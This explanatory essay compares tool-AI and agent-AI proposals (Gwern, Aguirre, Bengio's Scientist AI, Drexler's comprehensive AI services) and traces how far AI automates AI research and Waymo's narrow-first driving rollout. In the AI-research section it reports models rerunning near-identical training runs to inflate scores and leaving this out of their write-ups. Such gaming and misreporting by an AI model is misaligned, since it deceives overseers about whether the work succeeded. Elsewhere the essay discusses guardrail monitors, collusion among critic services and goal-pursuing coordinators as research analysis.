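The economic claim starts with what people want. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. Advice also leaves a person in the process, and that person becomes the bottleneck as the AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program takes 50 minutes to draft a plan and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and checking takes two-thirds of that time. The job can never take less than 10 minutes however fast the program gets, a limit computer engineers call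 Amdahl's law, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to drop the check.

People may also stop adding anything useful to a tool's work. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

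This claim has held up well in software. Early coding assistants showed programmers code to copy. By 2026, agents such as Claude Code edit the files, run the tests and try again when something fails, and programmers hand them whole tasks. Users can have Claude Code ask before it runs a command, but they can also turn many of these requests off, and Amdahl's law predicts that they will be tempted to. Waymo's cars also come close to Gwern's example, in which a passenger wants to arrive rather than receive directions.

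The claim is weaker where customers want information. A biologist who asks AlphaFold for the shape of a protein would gain little if it could also send emails. Advice also remains useful where mistakes are serious and a person can catch them. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. The strength of that pressure depends on how much human labour agents can replace. RAND researchers modelled this with two extreme scenarios: a Tool World, in which AI only makes people more productive, and an Agent World, in which AI does tasks at least as well as people and can copy itself, so a company can add workers by adding computers.

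Some products that only display information are hard to classify. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a person would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, so that recommendations would take account of their later effects on viewers. Gwern quotes the lead researcher as calling this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, partly because the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The system still only made suggestions, but it chose them for their effect on people. Gwern argues that even Google Maps is a borderline case, since Google presumably tests changes on its users to get them to use it more, and the directions alter the traffic.

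### Do agents learn better?

The claim about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose its data and computations. For example, a program might have to find the boundary between two categories on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval with each answer. Ten questions are then enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More generally, choosing the points reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

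Gwern finds similar gains at every stage of building an AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. During training, it can pick the examples it will learn the most from. Other programs can choose the network's design. Systems can also try things in an environment and learn from the results. AlphaGo, for example, went from about professional level to beyond any human by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when doing nothing is best, and it concerns performance, not safety.

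Systems that never explore can also be unreliable outside routine use. Go programs trained only on human games have had trouble with some very bad strategies, because competent players avoid them and so the programs had hardly seen them. Removing agency would not fix this kind of failure and might make it worse.

Since 2024, the most capable language models have given this claim considerable support. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to reason at length before they reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the company's early reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. But these reasoning models had first learned most of what they knew by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is closer to how Gwern describes tools. The essay also calls reinforcement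 learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Most of the "actions" on Gwern's list also take place inside a computer. A model can decide how long to think about a chemistry question without being allowed to order chemicals. AlphaGo could practise against itself and then only advise human players. The evidence therefore counts against tools that make no choices while they learn or compute, but it is much weaker evidence that a system needs freedom to act in the world once people are using it.

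Some knowledge has to come from the real world. A robot learns to grip objects by trying, and a business agent may meet unusual cases that no simulation contains. People could run the trials that a tool recommends and report back, as Karnofsky proposed, but that would be slower. How much this matters depends on whether skills learned in simulations and on code carry over to messier work, which Cotra and Narayanan disagree about.

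### Aguirre: no combination of all three

Recent versions of the tool argument differ on what to limit. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. He defines this combination as artificial general intelligence in his 2025 essay, Keep The Future Human, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building it, at least for now.

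*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay Keep The Future Human, describes what should exist instead. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the properties, such as an auction bidding program, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, or AlphaGo, which is extremely capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and need careful management. A Waymo car could count as a tool on Aguirre's definition, because it is autonomous and good at driving but can do nothing else, but Karnofsky's definition would make it an agent.

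Aguirre allows tools some autonomy as long as people make the important decisions and there are guarantees on what the system can do. A guarantee has to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as in other safety-critical industries. He hopes much of this can come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. They could perhaps extend it to the software that surrounds a large model, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove things about models themselves. Proving things about models is much harder because someone first has to state the desired property precisely, and a phrase like "does no harm" has no agreed mathematical form.

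He also expects people to combine many limited components into a system that is general as a whole but remains under control, an idea close to Drexler's AI services. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive under his plan, but argues that people can wait and still have nearly all the benefits later, whereas a disaster could be permanent. However, many people would miss those benefits because they would die in the meantime of diseases that faster progress could have cured.

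The plan also requires everyone who could build such systems to refrain from doing so. Aguirre proposes enforcing this with caps on computing power, and thinks the remaining tools are probably manageable "if there is will and coordination". General coding agents already have all three properties to a substantial degree, so his limit would restrict part of a business that several companies are trying to expand.

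### Scientist AI: general, without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed another version, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world from observations, without acting in it or trying to imitate or please people. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the data. Another part would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer as a probability.

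The system would keep several theories in play and weight each by how well the data support it. To estimate whether an action would cause harm, it would add up the risk under every theory:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% risk. The overall risk, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.1%. If the limit were 1%, that system would allow the action, while Scientist AI would block it.

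One proposed use of this calculation is a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they happen. The guardrail would depend on the quality of its theories, and if none of them included a way an action could go wrong, the weighted sum would miss it. Bengio and his colleagues also want Scientist AI to speed up research and to help people study whether they can build safe superintelligence at all.

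In June 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. The 2025 paper presented a design and a research plan but no trained system to test, so it could not show that a non-agentic AI would match the leading agents. AI developers already use separate models to monitor agents. These monitors do part of the guardrail's job, but they are usually ordinary language models without the proposed treatment of uncertainty.

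Scientist AI would answer questions on a wide range of subjects but be allowed to do little else. A single world model would cover physics, medicine and human behaviour, rather than starting with one reliable speciality and adding others. If it worked, it would support the claim that general intelligence does not require agency, but it would not show that developers should perfect small domains first.

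### Humanist superintelligence: expert in a domain

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI comes closer to the narrow-first path. In November 2025 he described "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that stays in the service of people, works on particular problems and tends to be domain-specific. He contrasted it with an unlimited, highly autonomous system. One of his main examples was medicine.

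In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its medical system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to about 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could ask for more history and order tests as it went. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20% on the cases they attempted, but they had to work without the colleagues, books and search engines they would normally have.

Like the airline's booking assistant, MAI-DxO is a narrow product built on general language models, which it prompts to act as several doctors. Suleyman's other examples included an AI companion for everyone, which would need a very wide scope. He is therefore promising to limit AI systems' permissions and autonomy more than he is planning to train narrow systems.

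| Proposal | What it limits | What can stay general |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Acting on its own answers | The subjects it covers |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Having autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Passive systems, or systems of limited ability |
| Scientist AI | Goals and action in the world | The questions it can answer |
| Humanist superintelligence | Domain and autonomy | The underlying model |

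### Which premises survive

Karnofsky's second premise, that programmers can separate calculation from execution, fits today's general models well, since they act only through the tools that people connect to them. But a capable model remains a tool only as long as the people who control it keep it that way. Anyone who can send it questions can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking for the next action, having a short program carry the action out, and sending back the result. The same would be true of Scientist AI if its operators let people ask which action would best achieve a goal.

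The premise about trickery holds in a weaker form. As Karnofsky said, deception serves no purpose in a program that scores plans by their results and prints them by a fixed method. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and Gwern notes that raters easily fall for text that is fluent but wrong. Training can then favour convincing answers over correct ones, even in a model that can only produce text.

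The fifth premise holds too, because human review still catches errors, but the value of review depends on how carefully people check. Suppose a tool gives one bad answer in 100 and its users catch 90% of the bad answers. They then miss one bad answer for every 1,000 answers the tool gives. If the tool improves to one bad answer in 500 but its users relax and catch only 40%, they miss 1.2 per 1,000.

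AlphaFold shows that tools can be extremely useful, but not whether they can be useful enough for people to forgo agents. The spread of coding agents has already refuted the first premise, that AI would stay in an advisory role by default. A company can make its own products safer by selling only tools, but protecting the public from other companies' agents would take the agreement and enforcement that Aguirre asks for. Scientist AI depends less on these because a guardrail is useful even when agents already exist, but the companies that run the agents would have to install it and accept delays when it blocks something.

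## Comprehensive AI services: general ability from many bounded systems

Most tool-AI proposals stop a system from acting on its own answers. Eric Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), lets systems act but gives each one a limited job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that a large enough collection of such systems could do everything people want from a general AI, although no single system could. CAIS is the fullest attempt to reach general ability by the narrow-first path, because each service has a small scope and the collection's scope widens as people add services.

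### What counts as a service

A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation, a bounded task because the program takes text in one language and returns the same text in another. The program has a fixed amount of computing power, and each job ends when it delivers the translation.

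A program built for one task may still know about any subject. A translator would do better if it understood chemistry, history and psychology, and Drexler had no objection to it being superintelligent at translation, meaning far better than any person. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Drexler's report in 2019, imagined a version of Google Translate that could handle puns across hundreds of languages but still did nothing except translate.

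A service can also be an agent, such as a car that drives a passenger to an address. Drexler wanted to avoid a different kind of system, which he called an AGI agent. This is a single program that can learn to do anything, rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world indefinitely.

### How services would produce new services

The collection becomes general because some of its services build others. Drexler reasoned that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research and development. By 2019 this had already begun on a small scale. Programs searched for better neural network designs and training settings, although people still had to define the range of options.

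Suppose a hospital wants software to read a kind of scan that no existing service can read. One service asks the doctors what they need and clears up anything ambiguous. Others propose a design, train a model and test it on scans held out of the training data. Another monitors the finished program in use and collects complaints for the next version. People do most of these steps at first, and AI takes them over one at a time. Each step AI takes over makes the next service easier to build, until the collection of services can supply a new one for almost any task on demand. Drexler counted that as general intelligence, which he defined as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities.

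The same process can improve AI itself. Research services find better training methods, and developers use these to build better services, including better research services. Drexler thought this was the most direct route to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up enormously. Unlike in the usual story of a self-improving machine, no program has to modify itself, because the improvement happens across a whole industry.

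### Why the builder need not have open-ended goals

Drexler argued that a system that can build any other system need not be the kind of general agent he wanted to avoid. He thought people confuse two meanings of intelligence. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. In humans the two usually go together, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing a version that never changes.

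A service that builds services could be a fixed program that receives a specification, delivers the new service and stops. The new service would not need the builder's skills. A translation service, for example, does not need to be able to train neural networks. Other services would build and upgrade the builder.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Some people infer that any highly capable AI would try to maximise something and gather resources to do so. Drexler replied that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. A program's utility function can also depend only on its current task. And a group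 of consistent agents need not behave like one big agent, since some may propose plans while others criticise them.

This shows that a builder can have bounded goals, but developers could still give it unbounded ones. A company that told its builder to keep improving sales indefinitely would have removed the time limit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in 2019, raised another problem. A model whose training has finished can still learn and plan while it runs, for example by keeping notes in an external memory, which can change even when the model itself is frozen.

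### A drug project as a set of services

The example below divides a drug project among several services to show how they might fit together. A real project would need many more.

| Service | What it sees | What it returns | What people decide next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target finder | Papers and genetic data on the disease | A ranked list of proteins to act on | Which protein to pursue |
| Shape predictor, such as AlphaFold | The protein's amino acid sequence | A predicted shape | Nothing |
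| Molecule designer | The shape and a list of required properties | Candidate molecules | Nothing |
| Toxicity predictor | The candidate molecules | Likely harms, with probabilities | Nothing |
| Critic from a rival supplier | The candidates and the predictions | Objections | Which molecules to make |
| Laboratory robot | Instructions for the approved molecules | Samples and test results | Whether to plan a human trial |
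| Trial planner | Test results and medical rules | A draft trial | Whether to run the trial |
| Trial monitor | Patient records without names | Warnings | Whether to stop the trial |

The molecule designer never receives the patients' identities and cannot order chemicals. The robot has a fixed stock of chemicals and makes only what people have approved. If the company also needs to predict whether a molecule will reach the brain, it can ask a development service to build a predictor.

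People make decisions at five points, and some of them, such as the regulator, work outside the company. Nobody has to give any of the services a full account of what is good for humanity. Drexler thought this was true of automated biomedical research in general.

The table leaves out a coordinator that decides which service to call and what to do when results conflict. Human managers could do this job, but much of the debate about Drexler's report is about what happens when an AI does it.

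### Do bounded tasks limit planning?

Drexler's case for safety has four main premises. The first is that a system with a bounded task has little reason or ability to make plans beyond it. People often worry that optimising an AI hard for a goal will make it more dangerous, but Drexler argued that it has the opposite effect when the task is bounded. A car optimised for racing, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise wasted computation, training will tend to remove any habit of working on something other than the task. His argument requires that the goal be limited in space, time and scope, and that the score penalise resource use and side effects.

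This premise looks weakest for the coordinator. *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, argued that combining services to perform new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. The coordinator might also have to carry out plans over very long periods. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. In the drug project, it might run for ten years and have access to the laboratory, the patient records and the budget.

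Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. For example, the drug company could use a new coordinator for each stage and have people approve the handover. No coordinator would then have a goal that lasted ten years. But each would have less incentive to prevent problems that only appear in later stages, and every handover would delay the company. The dilemma, as Ngo summed it up, is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single integrated agent.

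### Can people test the parts separately?

The second premise is that people can test and compare services before relying on them. Drexler accepted that neural networks would probably remain hard to understand from the inside, so he wanted engineers to control what information passes between them. A component cannot use or pass on information that it never received. Engineers can also log which services a system calls. A program that organises food production would be expected to call a food delivery service, but a call to a service that designs nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

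The objection is that the boundaries that make the parts easy to inspect also make the whole less capable. Suppose the toxicity predictor reports a 70% chance of liver damage. The molecule designer would do better if the report also identified which part of the molecule was responsible and why. Engineers can add that, but they have to know in advance what is worth passing on. A single network trained on the whole job could learn this during training. Ngo gave his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and keep revising that impression, and he couldn't see how to divide the work between one service for understanding and another for writing.

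Shah made the same point using the history of AI. In vision and language, systems trained end to end had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data grew. Drexler replied that integrated agents seem simpler only because their workings are hidden, and that they still have to contain all the same functions. This is a fair answer to the claim that an integrated agent would be simple, but it doesn't address Shah's claim that such an agent would perform better.

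The company would have to test the assembled system as well as the individual services, because errors compound across services just as they do across the steps of a task. Services can also fail in combination even when each works as specified. The design's advantage is that engineers have a better chance of finding where the assembled system failed.

### Can rival services check each other?

Drexler's third premise is that a client can set services against each other. One service proposes a plan and several others look for flaws in it, and the client can buy all of these services from different suppliers. He thought collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. A fixed program that keeps no memory of earlier rounds can't negotiate with another service or reciprocate its help.

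This works best if the rivals make different mistakes, and it may be too expensive. Ngo observed that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, merging them will probably be more efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow system costs $5 million to train from scratch, while a broad model costs $1 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each new job. A hundred narrow systems would cost $500 million, half the price of the broad model before adaptation. A thousand would cost $5 billion, while adapting one broad model to a thousand jobs would bring its total cost to $1.1 billion.

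Services that share a model may also share its blind spots. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of the serious flaws in a plan. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of the flaws (0.2³). But if half of each critic's misses come from a weakness in the shared model, all three will miss at least 10%. Drexler later pointed out that developers can make copies of a language model differ through extra training and instructions. That probably helps, although telling a model to be critical will not give it knowledge it lacks. Critics from different companies would be a stronger check, unless the companies had all trained their models on much the same data.

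### Are agents optional?

Drexler's fourth premise is that if services can do every useful task, including building new services, people have little reason to take on the extra trouble and risk of building an AGI agent. He expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because these matter more than tactical decisions, depend less on speed and leave time to evaluate advice. If someone did build a dangerous agent, superintelligent services would already exist to defend against it.

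Ngo doubted that people would stay in charge, because a company has little reason to employ a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's strategic advice. The company may then combine its AI services into a single system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no end point. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Gwern's argument that users will pay more for agents also supports Ngo's doubt.

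Someone could also assemble an agent on purpose. Drexler's report lists this among the risks, along with services that give more power to people who already mean harm. Defenders would have to be ready before anyone built such an agent. In 2019 readers asked why anyone would wait for them, rather than combine services into an agent, or use services to design one, as soon as this became possible. The report's partial answer is that building an AGI agent would take conceptual breakthroughs, while services would develop out of ordinary engineering. If the breakthroughs were unnecessary, defenders would have much less time.

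Ngo thought that services were much less likely than integrated agents to cause a catastrophe. He still wanted safety researchers to concentrate on agents, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes more risk (five percentage points) than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points). He also expected integrated agents to overtake services eventually, because the agents would be more efficient internally and would work harder at improving themselves.

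### What language models changed

Drexler offered his model both as a forecast and as advice. The forecast soon began to look less likely. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors learned from text on almost every subject, and a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers achieved broad ability first and then made specialised products from it, as in the general-first path.

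In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought the overall picture fitted well. Developers were using extra training and instructions to turn general models into products for particular jobs, and he concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. He thought language models had weakened, but not refuted, his argument that a single general system would be too complicated. General agents now looked easier to build than he had believed, and he thought people would probably build them.

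Drexler's description of how people use AI has proved more accurate than his account of where it would come from. Many companies do sell bounded services, such as the airline assistant that answers booking questions. But many of these services are limited only by what they are allowed to do, while Drexler's 2019 examples lacked the ability to do more. He could say then that a good translation program would never plan a car's route, but a translation product that runs on a general model may well be able to. The first premise is therefore much weaker now. Drexler's controls at the boundary still work, because a model without patient records cannot leak them, however much other information it has.

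### Open agency

Drexler's 2023 "open agency" model adapts the proposal to general models. It is based on how organisations carry out large projects. Some AI models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them. People choose a plan, then other systems carry out its parts within set budgets and schedules, and others monitor the results. A single integrated agent would do all of this internally, and people might see only the final action.

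The parts no longer have to be trained for narrow tasks. Copies of the same general model could fill several roles if each copy received only the information and permissions for its own role. In the drug project, one copy might draft the trial while another, with no access to the first one's reasoning, looked for dangers to patients. This makes open agency much easier to build today than the 2019 version, although the copies share blind spots. It also partly answers Ngo's objection about tasks that don't divide neatly, because a role can be as large as "write the whole plan". But the larger the role, the more the system's safety depends on one model and on how carefully people examine its plans.

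Companies using open agency would still face commercial pressure to skip the human choice. A company could build a system for every role and then let the top-rated plan go ahead automatically. The record of separate proposals and criticisms would help investigators after a failure, but nobody would have stopped the plan beforehand.

### How far AI has automated AI research

The scheme depends on AI taking over AI research, and several groups have tried to measure how far this has gone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. This follows Drexler's approach of treating research as a set of separate tasks that AI can take over at different times.

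Coding is the furthest along. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that most people he meets at the leading labs now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too.

Invention has proved harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models a complete research project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

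On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will be nearly two points above its average. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

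Newer models that had probably seen the human invention in their training data did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The inflated scores matter as much for Drexler's scheme as the low ones. A client who orders a new service needs to know whether it works, and a builder that grades its own work may report misleading scores. Drexler's plan to have separate services build and test would help with this particular fault, since an outside tester could have repeated the runs and averaged the results.

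Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise found that agents could do the engineering but struggled with other essential parts of research. The article warns that most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, so good scores may be weak evidence of ability in the rest of the work. METR has begun to add tasks that need judgment. In one, it asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

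AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's own contribution to research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

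Drexler was right that AI research would speed up as AI took over one task after another, well before it could do the whole job. He expected this to happen through specialised tools, with general agents arriving later if anyone wanted them. Instead, general agents such as Claude already do much of this research. His fourth premise relied on a period in which defenders would have powerful services and nobody would have general agents, and that period has not occurred.

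## Driverless first in a small area: Waymo

The narrow-first path has gone much further in driving than in AI research. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and has kept expanding to new areas since. It also publishes its mileage, so its record is the best evidence so far on whether a system can stay reliable as its scope grows.

### Google's employee trial

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its engineers first worked on a car that would do most of the driving but occasionally need a human to take over. Google lent these cars to employees for their commutes and filmed the trips. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) quotes a 2017 article by the journalist John Markoff, who learned from two former Google engineers that employees had climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving. Test drivers also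 dozed off. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said that people struggled to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

In about 2014 the project switched to a slow prototype with no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, so the people inside could not take over. The surviving accounts of the trial are anecdotes that don't show how often people stopped paying attention, though later research on human vigilance is consistent with them.

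Better software would not have solved the problem, because the less often a car needed help, the less practice its owner would have at taking over. *The Handoff Problem* describes a hypothetical car that needs help once every 15,000 miles. A typical owner would take over less than once a year, or about 50 times in a lifetime, and each time would face a situation too hard for the software.

Waymo's cars still get human help, but they do not need it within seconds. A car can stop somewhere safe when its software is uncertain and request advice from a remote worker, who does not drive it. *The Handoff Problem* reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty. Stopping can also cause problems. A power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets.

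### How Waymo approves and widens an area

Waymo starts with a detailed map of the area. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that the map gives the company a head start in checking that the software can drive there. Waymo tests the software on closed courses and in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Staff then assess the risk using several kinds of measurement and expert judgment, and the company releases the software only if they find no unreasonable risk. In California, Waymo also needs state permits.

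Waymo can exclude particular roads and kinds of weather from the approved scope by changing the cars' maps and operating rules. Once a service is running, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict driving, while a Safety Board decides on recalls. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means sending them new software or a new restriction.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, followed by a limited service in Austin in 2024. The service grew faster in each new city. Waymo's driverless cars first covered more than five million miles in a year in their fourth year in Phoenix, their third in San Francisco and their second in Los Angeles. By spring 2026 the company had added Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and it was selling 500,000 rides a week, ten times as many as in May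 2024.

This is some evidence that driving skill carries over from one city to the next, although Waymo also had more cars and more experienced staff by then. It doesn't show that skill would carry over to a different kind of task.

Waymo later expanded to freeways, starting public rides on them in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. Miami and Austin followed, and by November 2026 Waymo had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The other eight had still not opened to freeway rides.

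### The IIHS crash study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the source of the IIHS finding that Waymo crashes 68% less often than people. The main difficulty was counting crashes the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Until 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. But people don't report about half of their crashes to the police.

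The researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates and removed incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biased the count against the driverless cars. Of the 159 crashes they counted as reportable, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

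They compared these 64 with police-recorded crashes from the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
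| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between Waymo and human drivers runs from 60% to 75% lower for Waymo. The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo 48% below human drivers there.

Differences in where Waymo and people drove could skew an average over several cities. Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where people had the fewest recorded crashes per mile, while most of the human miles came from Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives an average of 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 67% below that, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

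The San Francisco comparison is also weakened by a difference in area: Waymo drove mainly in the city, but the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. If the city's crowded streets are harder to drive on than those in the surrounding areas, the 35% understates Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, though empty cars also add traffic. None of the crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence because, at the human rate in these areas, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Average human drivers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

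Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Still, earlier studies put Waymo's crash rate 64% below that of human drivers in 2017 and 55% below in 2024. The studies used different methods, so their figures do not form a trend, but there is no sign in them that Waymo became less safe as it moved into larger areas and removed the safety drivers.

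### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes more recent figures on its safety hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The hub still showed the June figures in late November.

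The percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. Because three is a small count, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance in that count.

The benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, again excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since those may be more dangerous than average. It also assumes that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported, which raises the human rate for those crashes by nearly half. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

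Waymo's hub lists a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with driving on the busiest city streets rather than across the whole region. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own method and 76% fewer by the IIHS method. This is strong evidence that its cars crash less, but the exact size of the advantage depends on the benchmark.

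The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a single death to show that it matched the human death rate. It does not settle whether Waymo matches that rate, because the hub's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and because Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, but Waymo's recalls provide some evidence of it.

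### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed the car but kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, suggests that the sensors worked but the software made the wrong decision.

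Waymo reduced the approved scope of all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day. New weather rules and map changes kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later the Safety Board decided on a recall. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to amend the report to describe one.

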